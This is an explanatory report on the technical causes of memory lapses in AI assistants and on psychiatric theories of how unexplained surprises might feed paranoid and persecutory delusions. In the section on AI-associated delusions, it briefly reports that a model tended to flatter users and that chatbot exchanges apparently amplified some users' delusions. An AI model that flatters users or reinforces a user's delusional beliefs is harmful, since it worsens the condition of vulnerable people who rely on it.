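# Unexplained memory loss in AI assistants and paranoid interpretation

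## Why do AI assistants forget, and what would a paranoid reading of it be?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, software trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Assistants regularly fail to recall, or wrongly recall, something a user has told them, and this report calls each such event a memory failure. The causes are technical and mostly mundane, but users seldom hear them. Paranoia, the belief that others intend harm, can start from an event that a person cannot explain, and psychiatrists have recently described patients whose delusions grew alongside heavy chatbot use. It is not known whether forgetting contributes to any of those delusions.

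In an invented example, a user named Ruth has talked to the same assistant every evening for five weeks, mostly about her brother Daniel, who is ill. The assistant has used his name every day. One evening she writes that Daniel had a bad night, and the assistant asks who Daniel is. She scrolls up and finds his name dozens of times in the assistant's own messages, but no explanation of what has changed.

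For that moment to end in a persecutory delusion, a firmly held and unfounded belief that somebody is harming her or means to, five things have to happen in order:

1. A memory failure occurs.
2. It surprises her. (Psychologists call the gap between what a person expected and what happened a prediction error.)
3. Nobody gives her a cause, neither the assistant nor the company.
4. She infers intent. Somebody removed Daniel, or the assistant is pretending not to know him.
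5. The inference hardens, until evidence against it no longer moves her.

The chain can break at any link. A user who expects chatbots to be forgetful is not surprised, and one who guesses at a software fault does not suspect intent. If, to use invented numbers, one case in ten got through each of the four later links, one memory failure in 10,000 would reach the end. But OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1 billion people a week in August 2026, so even a very rare outcome could affect many people. No study has yet followed users through all five links. Some links have been studied individually, and the first is by far the best documented.

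### Text that drops out of view

"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word, because in most cases the missing text never reached the model. Each time Ruth sends a message, the application gives the model the company's standing instructions, any stored notes about her, as much of the conversation as will fit, and the new message. The model produces a reply and keeps nothing. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account when it writes that reply, and the reply itself counts towards the limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text the model learned from in training.

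Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. The first ChatGPT could take in 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*), so it lost the beginning of a conversation after a handful of exchanges.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, truncation drops the oldest text first. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for programmers, describes two settings: "auto", which removes items from the beginning of the conversation, and "disabled", which makes the whole request fail with an error. ChatGPT's ordinary users can't choose between these. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026) says the app usually drops the earliest messages with no counter or warning, and sometimes ends the conversation with a notice that it has reached its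 maximum length. AI Toolbox sells a browser add-on and offers a gauge that shows how full the window is, so it has an interest in the problem, but the behaviour it describes is consistent with OpenAI's documentation. Even people who know the mechanism can be surprised by it. In a forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a programmer complained that the automatic setting was cutting anything above about 75,000 tokens down to around 72,000, far below the limits of the models in use.

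The arithmetic is simple. If the window holds W tokens, the application reserves R of them for other purposes, and an average exchange (one message and one reply) takes e tokens, then the window has room for (W − R)/e exchanges, rounded down. Take a window of 32,000 tokens, which is what OpenAI gave Plus and Business subscribers for quick answers in June 2026. Reserve 4,000 and allow 400 per exchange:

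(32,000 − 4,000) / 400 = 70

The 71st exchange pushes out the first. If Ruth has ten exchanges an evening in one long thread, her entire first evening is gone by the end of the eighth.

OpenAI explains in a footnote to *Pricing* that this reserve covers its own instructions, the user's stored memories and the model's internal processing, and that the space left for the user can change with the features in use. Notes about Ruth from earlier conversations therefore leave less room for the current one. If the reserve rose to 8,000 tokens, the same window would hold 60 exchanges.

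Context windows have since grown. AI Toolbox took the ChatGPT figures below from OpenAI's plan table in September 2026, and the Claude figure comes from Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The last column applies the worked example's assumptions to each figure.

| Assistant and plan | Window in tokens | Exchanges it holds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, instant answers | 27,000 | 57 |
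| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business, instant answers | 54,000 | 125 |
| ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, instant answers | 128,000 | 310 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business, Enterprise, reasoning models | 256,000 | 630 |
| ChatGPT Pro, reasoning models | 400,000 | 990 |
| Claude, paid plans, most current models | 1,000,000 | 2,490 |

The figures in the last column are upper limits. OpenAI estimates that the 27,000-token window leaves room for about 12 pages of input. Even at 500 words a page, that is only about 8,000 tokens, so the actual reserve on the free plan must be much larger than 4,000 tokens.

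Truncation alone is a poor explanation of Ruth's evening, though. It removes old text, and a name that comes up daily is also in the recent text. But it would remove the first evening's conversation, when she explained that Daniel is her brother and what is wrong with him. Without that explanation, the model would still have his name but would be quite likely to ask who he is.

Compaction could also cause the loss. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that compaction replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. A summary of five weeks might keep the sick brother and lose the name, or the reverse. Claude's paid plans compact conversations automatically near the context window's limit if the user has switched on code execution, and Anthropic tells customers that they may notice Claude "organizing its thoughts" while this happens. The model can still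 consult the full chat history, which helps but also makes the loss irregular, since a detail missing from one reply can turn up in the next. The model can also miss text that is still inside the window. One reason Anthropic gives for keeping conversations short is that response quality declines as they lengthen.

### Memory from one conversation to the next

Everything so far concerns a single thread. If Ruth opens a new chat each evening, the window starts empty, and the assistant has information about Daniel only through persistent memory, which is what it stores or looks up from earlier conversations to use in new ones.

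OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. The list depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and its entries went stale. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of the system, compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiled a picture of the user from past chats. The 2026 version relies on that process and revises its notes as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. OpenAI therefore designed the stored text about a person to change while they are away, and anyone who reads their memory summary twice, a month apart, may find differences they did not make.

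OpenAI tests recall by giving the model a request that depends on something the user said earlier and scoring whether the reply uses it correctly. For example, a user asks about a flash for "my photography setup", and only the earlier chats reveal which camera they own. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's results. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy about matters that change over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. The current system still misses about one fact in six and more than one preference in four on this test. OpenAI wrote the test, and its items are not a sample of ordinary talk, so these figures are not the odds that Ruth's assistant will forget Daniel on a given night. They do show that failure is routine in a system working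 as designed. As lapses become rarer, each one may also look stranger to a user who has come to rely on the memory.

An assistant can also fail to retrieve a fact that it has stored. OpenAI states in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation, and that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context seems likely to improve the answer. When the search fails or returns something else, the assistant may recognize Daniel on Monday, fail to recognize him on Tuesday, and recognize him again on Wednesday. Users will find this hard to distinguish from moodiness or pretence.

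Other failures come from settings. Ruth may have started a temporary chat, which creates no memories, or moved into a project whose memory excludes chats outside it. She may have switched off "Reference saved memories" without realising that this also switches off reference to past chats. Someone else may have changed the setting, since parents can manage memory on a linked teenager's account and administrators can manage it in a company workspace. In those cases, Ruth would be right to think that a particular person took the memory away.

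Deletion produces the opposite surprise. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came out of it, and removals take time to spread through the system, so an assistant may bring up a thing that its user believes is gone. The option "Don't mention this again" makes references to a subject rarer and leaves the source in place. And switching memory off does not end what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. A user who suspects that the assistant has access to more than it lets on will find, in these particular corners, that the suspicion has something in it. (OpenAI now lists some of the sources behind a personalised reply, though the list may be incomplete.)

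### A different model under the same name

Sometimes the memory is intact but the model has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from December 2026, describes several ways this can happen. A user whose setting is "Latest" moves to a newer model when one arrives. A user who reaches the limit on a reasoning model may continue with another model. ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. A model can also change under the same name. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol to give more focused answers and to offer a correction when agreement would not help. OpenAI announced that update, but providers also release minor updates without public notice, as Nicholls and colleagues point out.

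A change of model can make an assistant forget parts of a conversation, as well as alter its manner. By the plan figures above, a reasoning model can read all of a Plus subscriber's 100,000-token thread. If an instant model with a 54,000-token window takes over, nearly half the thread no longer fits, starting with the next reply.

One cause affects people who are already upset. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had begun to re-route sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The reason is good, but a frightened user may find that the assistant sounds cautious and unfamiliar just as their fear starts to show.

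| Event | What the user sees | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The assistant asks about something that is still on the screen further up | The window is full and the application has dropped the oldest text |
| Compaction | The gist survives, while names and exact words go missing or get muddled | A short summary has replaced the older part of the conversation |
| New or temporary chat | The assistant treats the user as a stranger | No stored information carried over |
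| Failed retrieval | The assistant recalls a fact one day and not the next | The system did not look the fact up, or picked out something else |
| Stale memory | The assistant assumes that the user is still abroad | Nothing has updated the stored note |
| Disabled memory | Personal details vanish from all chats | The user, a parent or an administrator has changed a setting |
| Incomplete deletion | The assistant mentions something the user thought gone | A saved memory has outlived the chat it came from |
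| Change of model | The tone or ability shifts overnight, or halfway through a thread | The default has moved, an allowance has run out, or the company has updated the model |

### Complaint, suspicion and delusion

Ruth knows none of this. What would make her reading of the event a paranoid one?

Paranoia ranges from passing suspicion to persecutory delusion, and the milder forms are much more common. *Concomitants of paranoia in the general population* (2011) analysed a survey of 7,281 people in England, weighted to represent the country. In the previous year, 18.6% had felt that people were against them, and 1.8% reported potential plots to cause them serious harm. Both were associated with youth, poverty, being single, weak social support, insomnia and cannabis use, among many other factors. The researchers noted that some of these might contribute to paranoia while others might result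 from it. *The structure of paranoia in the general population* (2013) used a survey of 8,580 people to test the prediction that persecutory ideas build on more common ones: mistrust, sensitivity about how others behave, and "ideas of reference", the sense that unrelated events are about oneself.

If that is right, a memory failure need not create suspicion from nothing. Plenty of users arrive with some.

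Suspicion is also different from complaint. Suppose Ruth decides that the company lets its assistant forget so that people will pay for a better plan. That is a complaint about a business, and it has some basis, since OpenAI advertises limited memory and context on its free plan and maximum memory and context on its most expensive one. She could find out whether her plan explains this particular lapse. Her belief doesn't single her out, and it assumes only an ordinary commercial motive.

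Suppose instead she wonders whether someone has broken into her account and deleted Daniel from the assistant's memory. This is suspicion, because she has a hostile person in mind. She may be wrong, but accounts do get broken into, and a sensible person might change the password, check the memory settings and let the matter drop. If she takes untouched settings as proof of the intruder's skill, thinks about little else and no explanation changes her mind, she is moving towards a delusion, which psychiatrists define as a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change.

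The thought is nearly the same in both versions, but its hold on her differs. In *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) similarly advise clinicians to give more weight to conviction, preoccupation, distress and the effect on a person's life than to how plausible the belief sounds. Their reason is that real technology now does things that would have sounded mad a decade ago. They add that clinicians need to understand the technology, or they may mistake an accurate observation for a symptom.

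Their review also describes the closest parallel to Ruth's case in the clinical literature, a study by Burns and colleagues of 228 adults in treatment for psychosis in the United States. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 had delusions involving technology. Routine events such as a router resetting, an app's logo changing or text messages disappearing over time could set off persecutory fears, and users with little digital experience seemed especially prone to this. The disappearing messages resemble the vanished name in Ruth's case. But these people were already patients, so the study supports only the claim that someone with an existing psychosis can interpret a technical glitch as a threat. It leaves open whether a glitch could start a psychosis.

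### How common are AI-associated delusions?

Newspapers use the term "AI psychosis", but Nicholls and colleagues prefer "AI-associated delusions", which covers delusions that arise or worsen alongside chatbot use. They prefer it partly because the reported cases mostly lack the hallucinations and disordered thought of a full psychotic illness, and partly because it doesn't imply causation.

The reported delusions are more often grandiose than persecutory, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), so most do not resemble the end of Ruth's chain. The recurring themes are a spiritual mission or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and an AI that returns the user's love. Persecutory cases exist, and some have been grave. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a man whose paranoia allegedly grew through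 exchanges with a chatbot until he killed his mother and then himself. If forgetting matters, it probably matters in the persecutory cases, which are the minority, and it is uncertain how common these delusions are overall.

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million users at the time, so Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this is roughly 560,000 people a week. They add that nobody outside OpenAI has validated its estimate.

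OpenAI warned that detecting anything so rare means accepting some false positives. Suppose one user in 10,000 really shows such signs in a given week, and the detector catches nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000. Out of a million users, it would flag about 590, or 0.06%, and some 500 of those would be false alarms. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate, so its 0.07% could be mostly real cases or mostly false alarms. Even a perfect count would not show what caused the signs. People with psychosis use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else, and many of its hundreds of millions of users will have psychosis.

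Hospital records give firmer diagnoses but much smaller numbers. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They found 73 patients with a primary diagnosis involving psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 had experienced AI psychosis. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 (60.7%) were in a first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other groups.

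That last result may mean that people at the start of an illness are the most exposed, but it fits equally well with their clinicians asking the most questions about recent habits. Most of the AI psychosis cases came after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's tendency to flatter, but chatbot use was also growing over the same years, and timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

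A Danish study points to a similar scale. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that a review of psychiatric notes found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. According to PsyPost, the notes covered nearly 54,000 patients, so the rate was about seven in 10,000. This is likely an undercount, since a search of notes finds only what clinicians thought to write down. But John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that the wave of such patients he expected after reading the news never came.

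The direction of cause is unclear in all of this. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist working on a chat-log study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), calls it a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Some patients with psychosis use chatbots a great deal, he says, but nobody yet knows how the two are connected. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes them worse.

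None of these counts records whether an assistant had forgotten anything. The Vanderbilt raters sorted each case by the role AI had played: catalyst (it set off new symptoms), amplifier (it worsened existing ones), co-author (it helped build the story) or object (the delusion was about the AI). Amplifier was the most common, at 64.3%. A patient who became frightened because a chatbot lost her brother's name might have been classed under catalyst or object, but only if she had mentioned it and someone had written it in the notes.

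## How do theories of delusion use prediction error?

The hospital counts cannot show whether a chatbot's lapse ever contributed to a delusion, so this section turns to theories of how delusions start. Several leading theories begin with prediction error, the second link in Ruth's chain, and try to explain how it can lead to a fixed false belief. But psychiatrists and neuroscientists developed these theories mainly to explain schizophrenia, and the theories fit Ruth's evening less well than readers might expect from the shared term.

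### A rule for learning from surprise

Most of these accounts build on some version of this rule:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the outcome minus the expectation, so it is negative when the outcome is worse than expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the expectation.

Suppose Ruth puts the chance that the assistant will recall Daniel at 0.9. A successful recall counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so when the assistant asks who Daniel is, the error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, her expectation drops to 0.81, and she trusts the assistant almost as much as before. With a rate of 0.6, it drops to 0.36, and she expects the assistant to fail more often than not.

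If the assistant gets Daniel right the following evening, the slow learner moves from 0.81 to about 0.83 and the fast one from 0.36 to about 0.74. A high learning rate makes Ruth react strongly to an error, but it also lets good evidence repair most of the damage in one night, whereas delusions persist despite contrary evidence. The rule also contains nothing about other people's intentions. A theory of persecutory delusions therefore has to add one mechanism that leads a person to blame an error on someone's hostility, and another that maintains the belief afterwards.

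### Errors with nothing behind them

The best-known addition concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Neuroscientists found in the 1990s that dopamine cells signal reward prediction errors, firing more when a reward is better than expected. In the early 2000s the psychiatrists Andreas Heinz and Shitij Kapur each proposed that in schizophrenia the brain releases dopamine at moments unrelated to what is happening around the person. Whatever the person is attending to then seems more important than it is, an effect called aberrant salience. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) gives the example of someone who notices the colours of the doors along a street, feels that the pattern must mean something, and concludes that an unknown organisation is sending a secret message.

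The idea suits the eerie early phase of psychosis, when everything seems significant and nothing is yet explained. It also suits ideas of reference that have hardened into delusions. But Heinz and Kapur said little about how the other kinds of delusion arise, as García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*

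The neuroscientist Philip Corlett, the psychiatrist Paul Fletcher and colleagues extended the idea from reward to learning in general. They published a first version in 2007 and revised it in Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016), *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis*. In their account, when error signals arise at the wrong time or are too strong, the person feels strongly that something has changed and that their picture of the world is wrong. They start to see connections between unrelated events, and those connections direct their attention to things that seem to support the new belief. Because the errors don't come from the world, no belief about the world can stop them, so the person keeps revising, and each explanation can end up further from reality than the last.

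In Corlett and Fletcher (2015), *Delusions and prediction error*, the errors that matter are responses to events "that really ought not to be surprising". Ruth's case is different, because an assistant that has used a name daily for five weeks and then asks whose it is ought to surprise anyone. A brain that responds with a large error is working properly. A true explanation would also settle the matter, if somebody gave it to her. The basic theory therefore makes no prediction about what real surprises do to healthy people. For someone already prone to stray error signals, it implies that the assistant's ordinary replies would sometimes seem strange too, even on evenings when it had forgotten nothing.

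The main evidence for the account comes from a brain-imaging study that Corlett and colleagues published in 2007. People with delusions and healthy volunteers learned which foods gave a fictional patient an allergic reaction, while a scanner recorded activity in the right prefrontal cortex, a region that earlier experiments had linked to prediction error. Bortolotti and Miyazono report that in the healthy group, the region was much more active when a prediction failed than when it came true. In the group with delusions, they write, this difference was smaller, as if correct predictions were also surprising. Corlett and colleagues add that the patients were in a first episode of psychosis and that the abnormality was greater in those with more severe delusions. They also report a similar pattern in healthy volunteers on ketamine, an anaesthetic that can briefly produce psychosis-like experiences.

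A later version of the task, in Corlett and Fletcher (2012), *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, better isolates the misplaced error. Seventeen healthy volunteers imagined they were allergists treating a "Mr X". They saw pictures of his meals and pressed a button to predict whether he would react, holding it down longer the surer they were.

1. Mr X eats bananas and has a reaction, ten times over.
2. He eats bananas with mushrooms and has the same reaction, six times.
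3. He eats mushrooms alone.

Bananas already predict everything that happens in the second stage, so there should be no prediction error and nothing to learn about mushrooms. Psychologists call this blocking, and on average the volunteers showed it. But those whose right prefrontal cortex responded most in the second stage, when nothing surprising happened, tended to predict a reaction to mushrooms in the third. The volunteers had also filled in questionnaires about odd beliefs, such as belief in telekinesis. When Corlett and Fletcher returned to the data in 2015, they found a correlation of 0.5 between magical beliefs and wrongly blaming the mushrooms. With only 17 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about 0.03 to 0.79.

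Other researchers have been less convinced. Griffiths and colleagues, reviewing the early scans in 2014, objected that the trials being compared differed in more than surprise, and that the brain differences were not matched by clear differences in behaviour. Corlett and Fletcher defended the comparisons by citing their earlier experiments, but agreed that no single experiment isolates prediction error beyond doubt. Humpston, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of absence*, found no relationship between behavioural measures of prediction error and delusion-like traits in healthy people. They also list several studies in which weak blocking was associated with negative symptoms, such as apathy and withdrawal, or with non-paranoid symptoms, which makes it harder to explain paranoia in particular.

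### How much weight an error gets

So far the learning rate has been a number out of nowhere. The predictive coding account, which Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018) review in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, gives it a source. On this view the brain is a hierarchy that constantly predicts its own input. Higher levels send predictions down, and lower levels send back the errors. How much an error counts depends on precision, which is the inverse of variance and roughly means reliability. If the belief and the evidence both follow bell curves, the learning rate for a single update is:

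precision of the evidence / (precision of the evidence + precision of the prior belief)

If Ruth's prior belief has a precision of 9 and tonight's evidence has a precision of 1, her learning rate is 1/10, or 0.1. If the precisions are 2 and 3, it is 3/5, or 0.6. These are the learning rates of the slow and fast learners described earlier. The fast learner is less certain of her old belief about the assistant and treats tonight's lapse as more reliable evidence.

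In the standard version of the account, psychosis involves prior beliefs that are too imprecise, sensory evidence that is too precise, or both, so the brain gives prediction errors too much weight. Some of the supporting evidence comes from studies of vision and eye movements rather than beliefs. People with psychosis resist certain visual illusions that work only when the viewer has strong expectations. They are also worse than others at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes, but better at tracking it when it changes course unpredictably.

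Delusions persist despite prediction errors, which is difficult for this account to explain. In the formula's terms, a delusion has very high prior precision, but the account began by saying that this precision was too low. Sterzer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the persistence of delusions as an open question. One possibility is that expectations are weak at the low, perceptual levels of the hierarchy and the person compensates by relying on strong abstract beliefs. Another is that recalling a delusion strengthens it when the evidence fails to settle whether it is true. Corlett and Fletcher suggest this based on a similar effect in crabs, where reminding the animals of a danger they had learned to expect, without properly disproving it, strengthened the memory.

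Corlett and colleagues give another reason why people hold on to delusions. A frightening explanation can be easier to live with than an unexplained fear, so the person who finds one rehearses it. They also describe how people expand a delusion to explain away objections. Someone who believes that his wife is an impostor sees the family hug her and decides that the family is part of the deception. Taking untouched account settings as proof of a skilled intruder would be the same kind of reasoning.

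These suggestions are plausible, but together they allow the account to explain the start of a delusion by weak priors, and its persistence and some hallucinations by strong ones. Sterzer and colleagues say that a theory flexible enough to explain everything would be of little use, and they call for experiments that could prove the account wrong.

### Bad luck or a changed world

One branch of this work is closer to Ruth's problem because it concerns how people interpret real surprises. Corlett and colleagues give the example of an apple tree without apples. The bare tree violates an expectation, but nobody concludes that apple trees have stopped bearing fruit, because there are many ordinary explanations, such as the season. If Ruth knew about context windows, she might likewise have an ordinary explanation for the missing name.

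In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) distinguish expected from unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the variation a person already allows for, such as the lapses of a chatbot known to be forgetful. Unexpected uncertainty is the sense that the rules have changed, which calls for new beliefs. The same lapse can produce either kind, depending on the user's volatility prior, which is their existing belief about how changeable the assistant is.

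To measure it, the researchers used the hierarchical Gaussian filter, a mathematical model of a person who learns on three levels at once.

| Level | In a card game with three decks | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did this card win or lose? | Did the assistant know who Daniel was tonight? |
| 2 | How good is each deck? | How reliable is its memory of him? |
| 3 | How often do the good and bad decks change places? | How often does that reliability itself change? |

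The third level controls the speed of learning at the second. In the model, a deck's value drifts from one turn to the next with a variance of

exp(κx₃ + ω₂)

where x₃ is the person's current belief about volatility, κ (kappa) is how strongly that belief affects learning about the decks, and ω₂ is a constant background rate. With invented values of κ = 0.5 and ω₂ = −2, a player for whom x₃ is 0 assumes a variance of about 0.14. For a player with x₃ at 2 it is about 0.37, nearly three times as much, so the second player abandons old beliefs far more readily after the same card. One more parameter, ω₃, governs how quickly the belief about volatility itself changes. Researchers never observe these quantities. They estimate them, by searching for the values that best account for a player's choices.

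Reed and colleagues had people play such a game for 160 turns. Each card won 100 points or lost 50. At first the best deck won 90% of the time, the middle one 50% and the worst 10%. Players knew that the best deck might change, but not when or why. The odds moved between decks once a player had chosen the best one in nine of ten consecutive turns, and also after each break. Halfway through, without warning, the decks became harder to tell apart, with odds of 80%, 40% and 20%.

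Thirty-two people played in the laboratory, and 11 of them scored high on a questionnaire about paranoid personality traits. Another 307 people played online, and 73 of them scored high. The online game had four versions, which differed in whether and how the odds changed midway.

The two groups differed most clearly after a win. Online, the more paranoid players switched decks after 12% of wins, compared with 6% for the others. The gap was larger in the laboratory (24% against 8% in the first half), but with so few people it was not statistically significant. After a loss, the two groups behaved much alike, so the more paranoid players were not especially sensitive to disappointment. For Ruth, the nearest equivalent would be losing faith in the assistant on an evening when it had remembered Daniel correctly.

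Reed and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, with one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones, and found no difference in these rates between the groups. A difference appeared only when the model included beliefs about volatility. In the laboratory, the more paranoid players started with higher volatility priors, meaning they expected the decks to change places often. They didn't revise that expectation much between the two halves, while the others did. They also had higher values of κ, so a sense of instability had more effect on their beliefs about the decks.

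Online, however, the higher volatility priors appeared in only one of the four versions, the one that copied the laboratory game. That version had 16 highly paranoid players. The difference in κ also appeared only in that version, though its link with paranoia did remain after the researchers adjusted for depression and anxiety, which were also more common among the paranoid players.

The study's third experiment was on rats. Methamphetamine can bring on paranoia in people who use it heavily, so Reed and colleagues reanalysed data from rats that had received either escalating doses of the drug or salt water over 23 days. The animals poked their noses into one of three holes for a sugar pellet, with odds of 70%, 30% and 10% that sometimes swapped. Seven rats completed the drug course and ten the salt-water one. After the drug, the rats switched more often following a win, as the paranoid people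 had, and their estimated volatility priors rose. (Unlike the people, they also kept returning to holes that had just failed them.)

Rats presumably don't feel social suspicion, which supports the idea that this way of learning doesn't depend on it. Because the researchers administered the methamphetamine, the result also shows that the drug caused the erratic learning, whereas the human comparisons cannot show cause and effect. But the drug might produce erratic learning and paranoia by separate routes.

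Another reason for caution is that the model estimates some of its parameters poorly. To check a model of this kind, researchers simulate players with known parameter values and see whether the fitting procedure recovers them. The correlation between known and recovered values was good for ω₂, at 0.70, but only 0.31 for κ. For ω₃ and the volatility prior it was under 0.2, too low to distinguish from chance. The volatility prior is the study's most quotable finding, but it is one of the quantities the model measures worst. The increase in switching after wins is a direct count of participants' choices, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

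None of this yet explains why someone would come to believe in an enemy. Reed and colleagues suggest that believing in a persecutor makes an unstable world feel less random, because the danger then has a source. Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024), in *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, add that other people are natural suspects because they often do cause unpredictable events and their intentions are hard to read. They also note that paranoia and erratic card choices rose together during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the card game measures learning about decks, so the step from "this keeps changing" to "somebody is changing it", the fourth link in Ruth's chain, is the researchers' interpretation.

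### Results that do not fit

Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues gave both the card game and the food-allergy task to 452 people, of whom 181 were at high risk of psychosis, 161 were seeking help for other problems and 110 were healthy. Once again, the 65 people who scored high for paranoia switched more after wins. In the food-allergy task, they wrongly blamed the mushrooms. People strongly convinced of odd, non-paranoid beliefs also did this, but the two groups seem to have made this mistake in different ways.

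People with non-paranoid beliefs learned normally about the other foods but made a specific mistake about the redundant one, while paranoid people had lower learning rates and learned poorly about all the foods. The rule from the start of this section shows how slow learning could lead to the same mistake. After ten meals, a learner with a rate of 0.6 is practically certain about bananas, but one with a rate of 0.1 has reached only about 0.65 (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That leaves an error of about 0.35 when mushrooms are added to the meal, so the slower learner puts some of the blame on them.

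This conflicts with the intuitive story, in which a paranoid user overreacts to one lapse, because it suggests that a paranoid Ruth would be the slower learner of the two. The association was modest, and it weakened when the researchers also accounted for depression and hallucinations. In the card game, paranoid players were slow to change their belief about how volatile the game was, and this result held after the same adjustments. Volatility priors did not differ between the groups this time. Two studies from overlapping teams thus report the same behaviour but explain it with different parameters. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues say that changing the allowed range of the parameters can shift an effect from one parameter to another, and that a better model may exist.

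A brain-imaging study by García-León and colleagues offers a more direct challenge. It tested 78 patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 43 healthy people in Barcelona. Participants chose between two symbols for 16 turns before a new pair appeared. In half the pairs, one symbol paid a ten-cent coin 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants had to work out which was which. In the other half, both symbols paid equally often. The researchers used the learning rule to calculate the prediction error on every turn, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it.

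Error-related activity differed between patients and controls in only two small areas at the back of the brain, neither with a known role in reward. Their learning rates were also similar, at 0.39 and 0.45. But among the patients, those with worse delusions had weaker error-related activity in several areas, including parts of the frontal cortex and the caudate nucleus, a deep structure involved in reward learning. Patients who saw more personal meaning in unrelated events showed a broadly similar pattern. Aberrant salience theory would imply stronger signals.

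García-León and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Chaotic dopamine release might obscure the real signal with noise, or the scanner, which averages over seconds, might miss bursts that last milliseconds. The first explanation has some appeal because, if error signals fire at random moments, brain activity will follow the real errors less closely and the scan will show a weaker relationship. It could also explain the 2007 food-allergy result, where the difference between surprising and unsurprising trials shrank too. But if both stronger and weaker activity support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

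The study has limits. All the patients were on antipsychotic drugs, which act on dopamine. The researchers excluded 13 people who performed too badly on the task, and these may have been the people with the most disturbed learning. They also didn't separate persecutory delusions from other kinds. The task involved money, whereas the 2007 study tested learning about causes. That difference may matter, because Corlett and colleagues had already found that delusion scores in their patients correlated with the prefrontal signal from the food-allergy task but not with the signals from a reward task. Still, this study was much larger than most of those that support the theory, and its result was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

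### Is one fault enough?

Two-factor theorists think strange experiences contribute to delusions but aren't enough to cause them. Their favourite example is the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Most people's bodies respond more strongly to a familiar face than to a stranger's, for instance through a change in sweating. In people with Capgras delusion this difference is missing. A man with the delusion may see a woman who looks like his wife but doesn't feel like her, which an impostor would explain.

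But some people with damage to a lower, central part of the frontal lobes also lack the difference, and they do not think their wives are impostors. The argument is that people with the delusion must therefore have a second fault, in how they judge beliefs. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a disagreement about what this fault is. Some theorists think it lies in adopting the strange belief. Others think adopting the belief is reasonable, given the experience, and that the fault lies in failing to drop it as contrary evidence accumulates.

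Corlett and colleagues reply that the two faults may be a single fault. If perceiving and believing both work by weighing predictions against errors, disturbed error signals could impair perception at low levels of the hierarchy and judgement at higher levels. Bortolotti and Miyazono think the two approaches can be combined. That may be right, but some patients have the odd experience and no delusion. The difference between them and patients who do develop delusions still needs explaining, whether it is called a second factor or a disturbance at a higher level.

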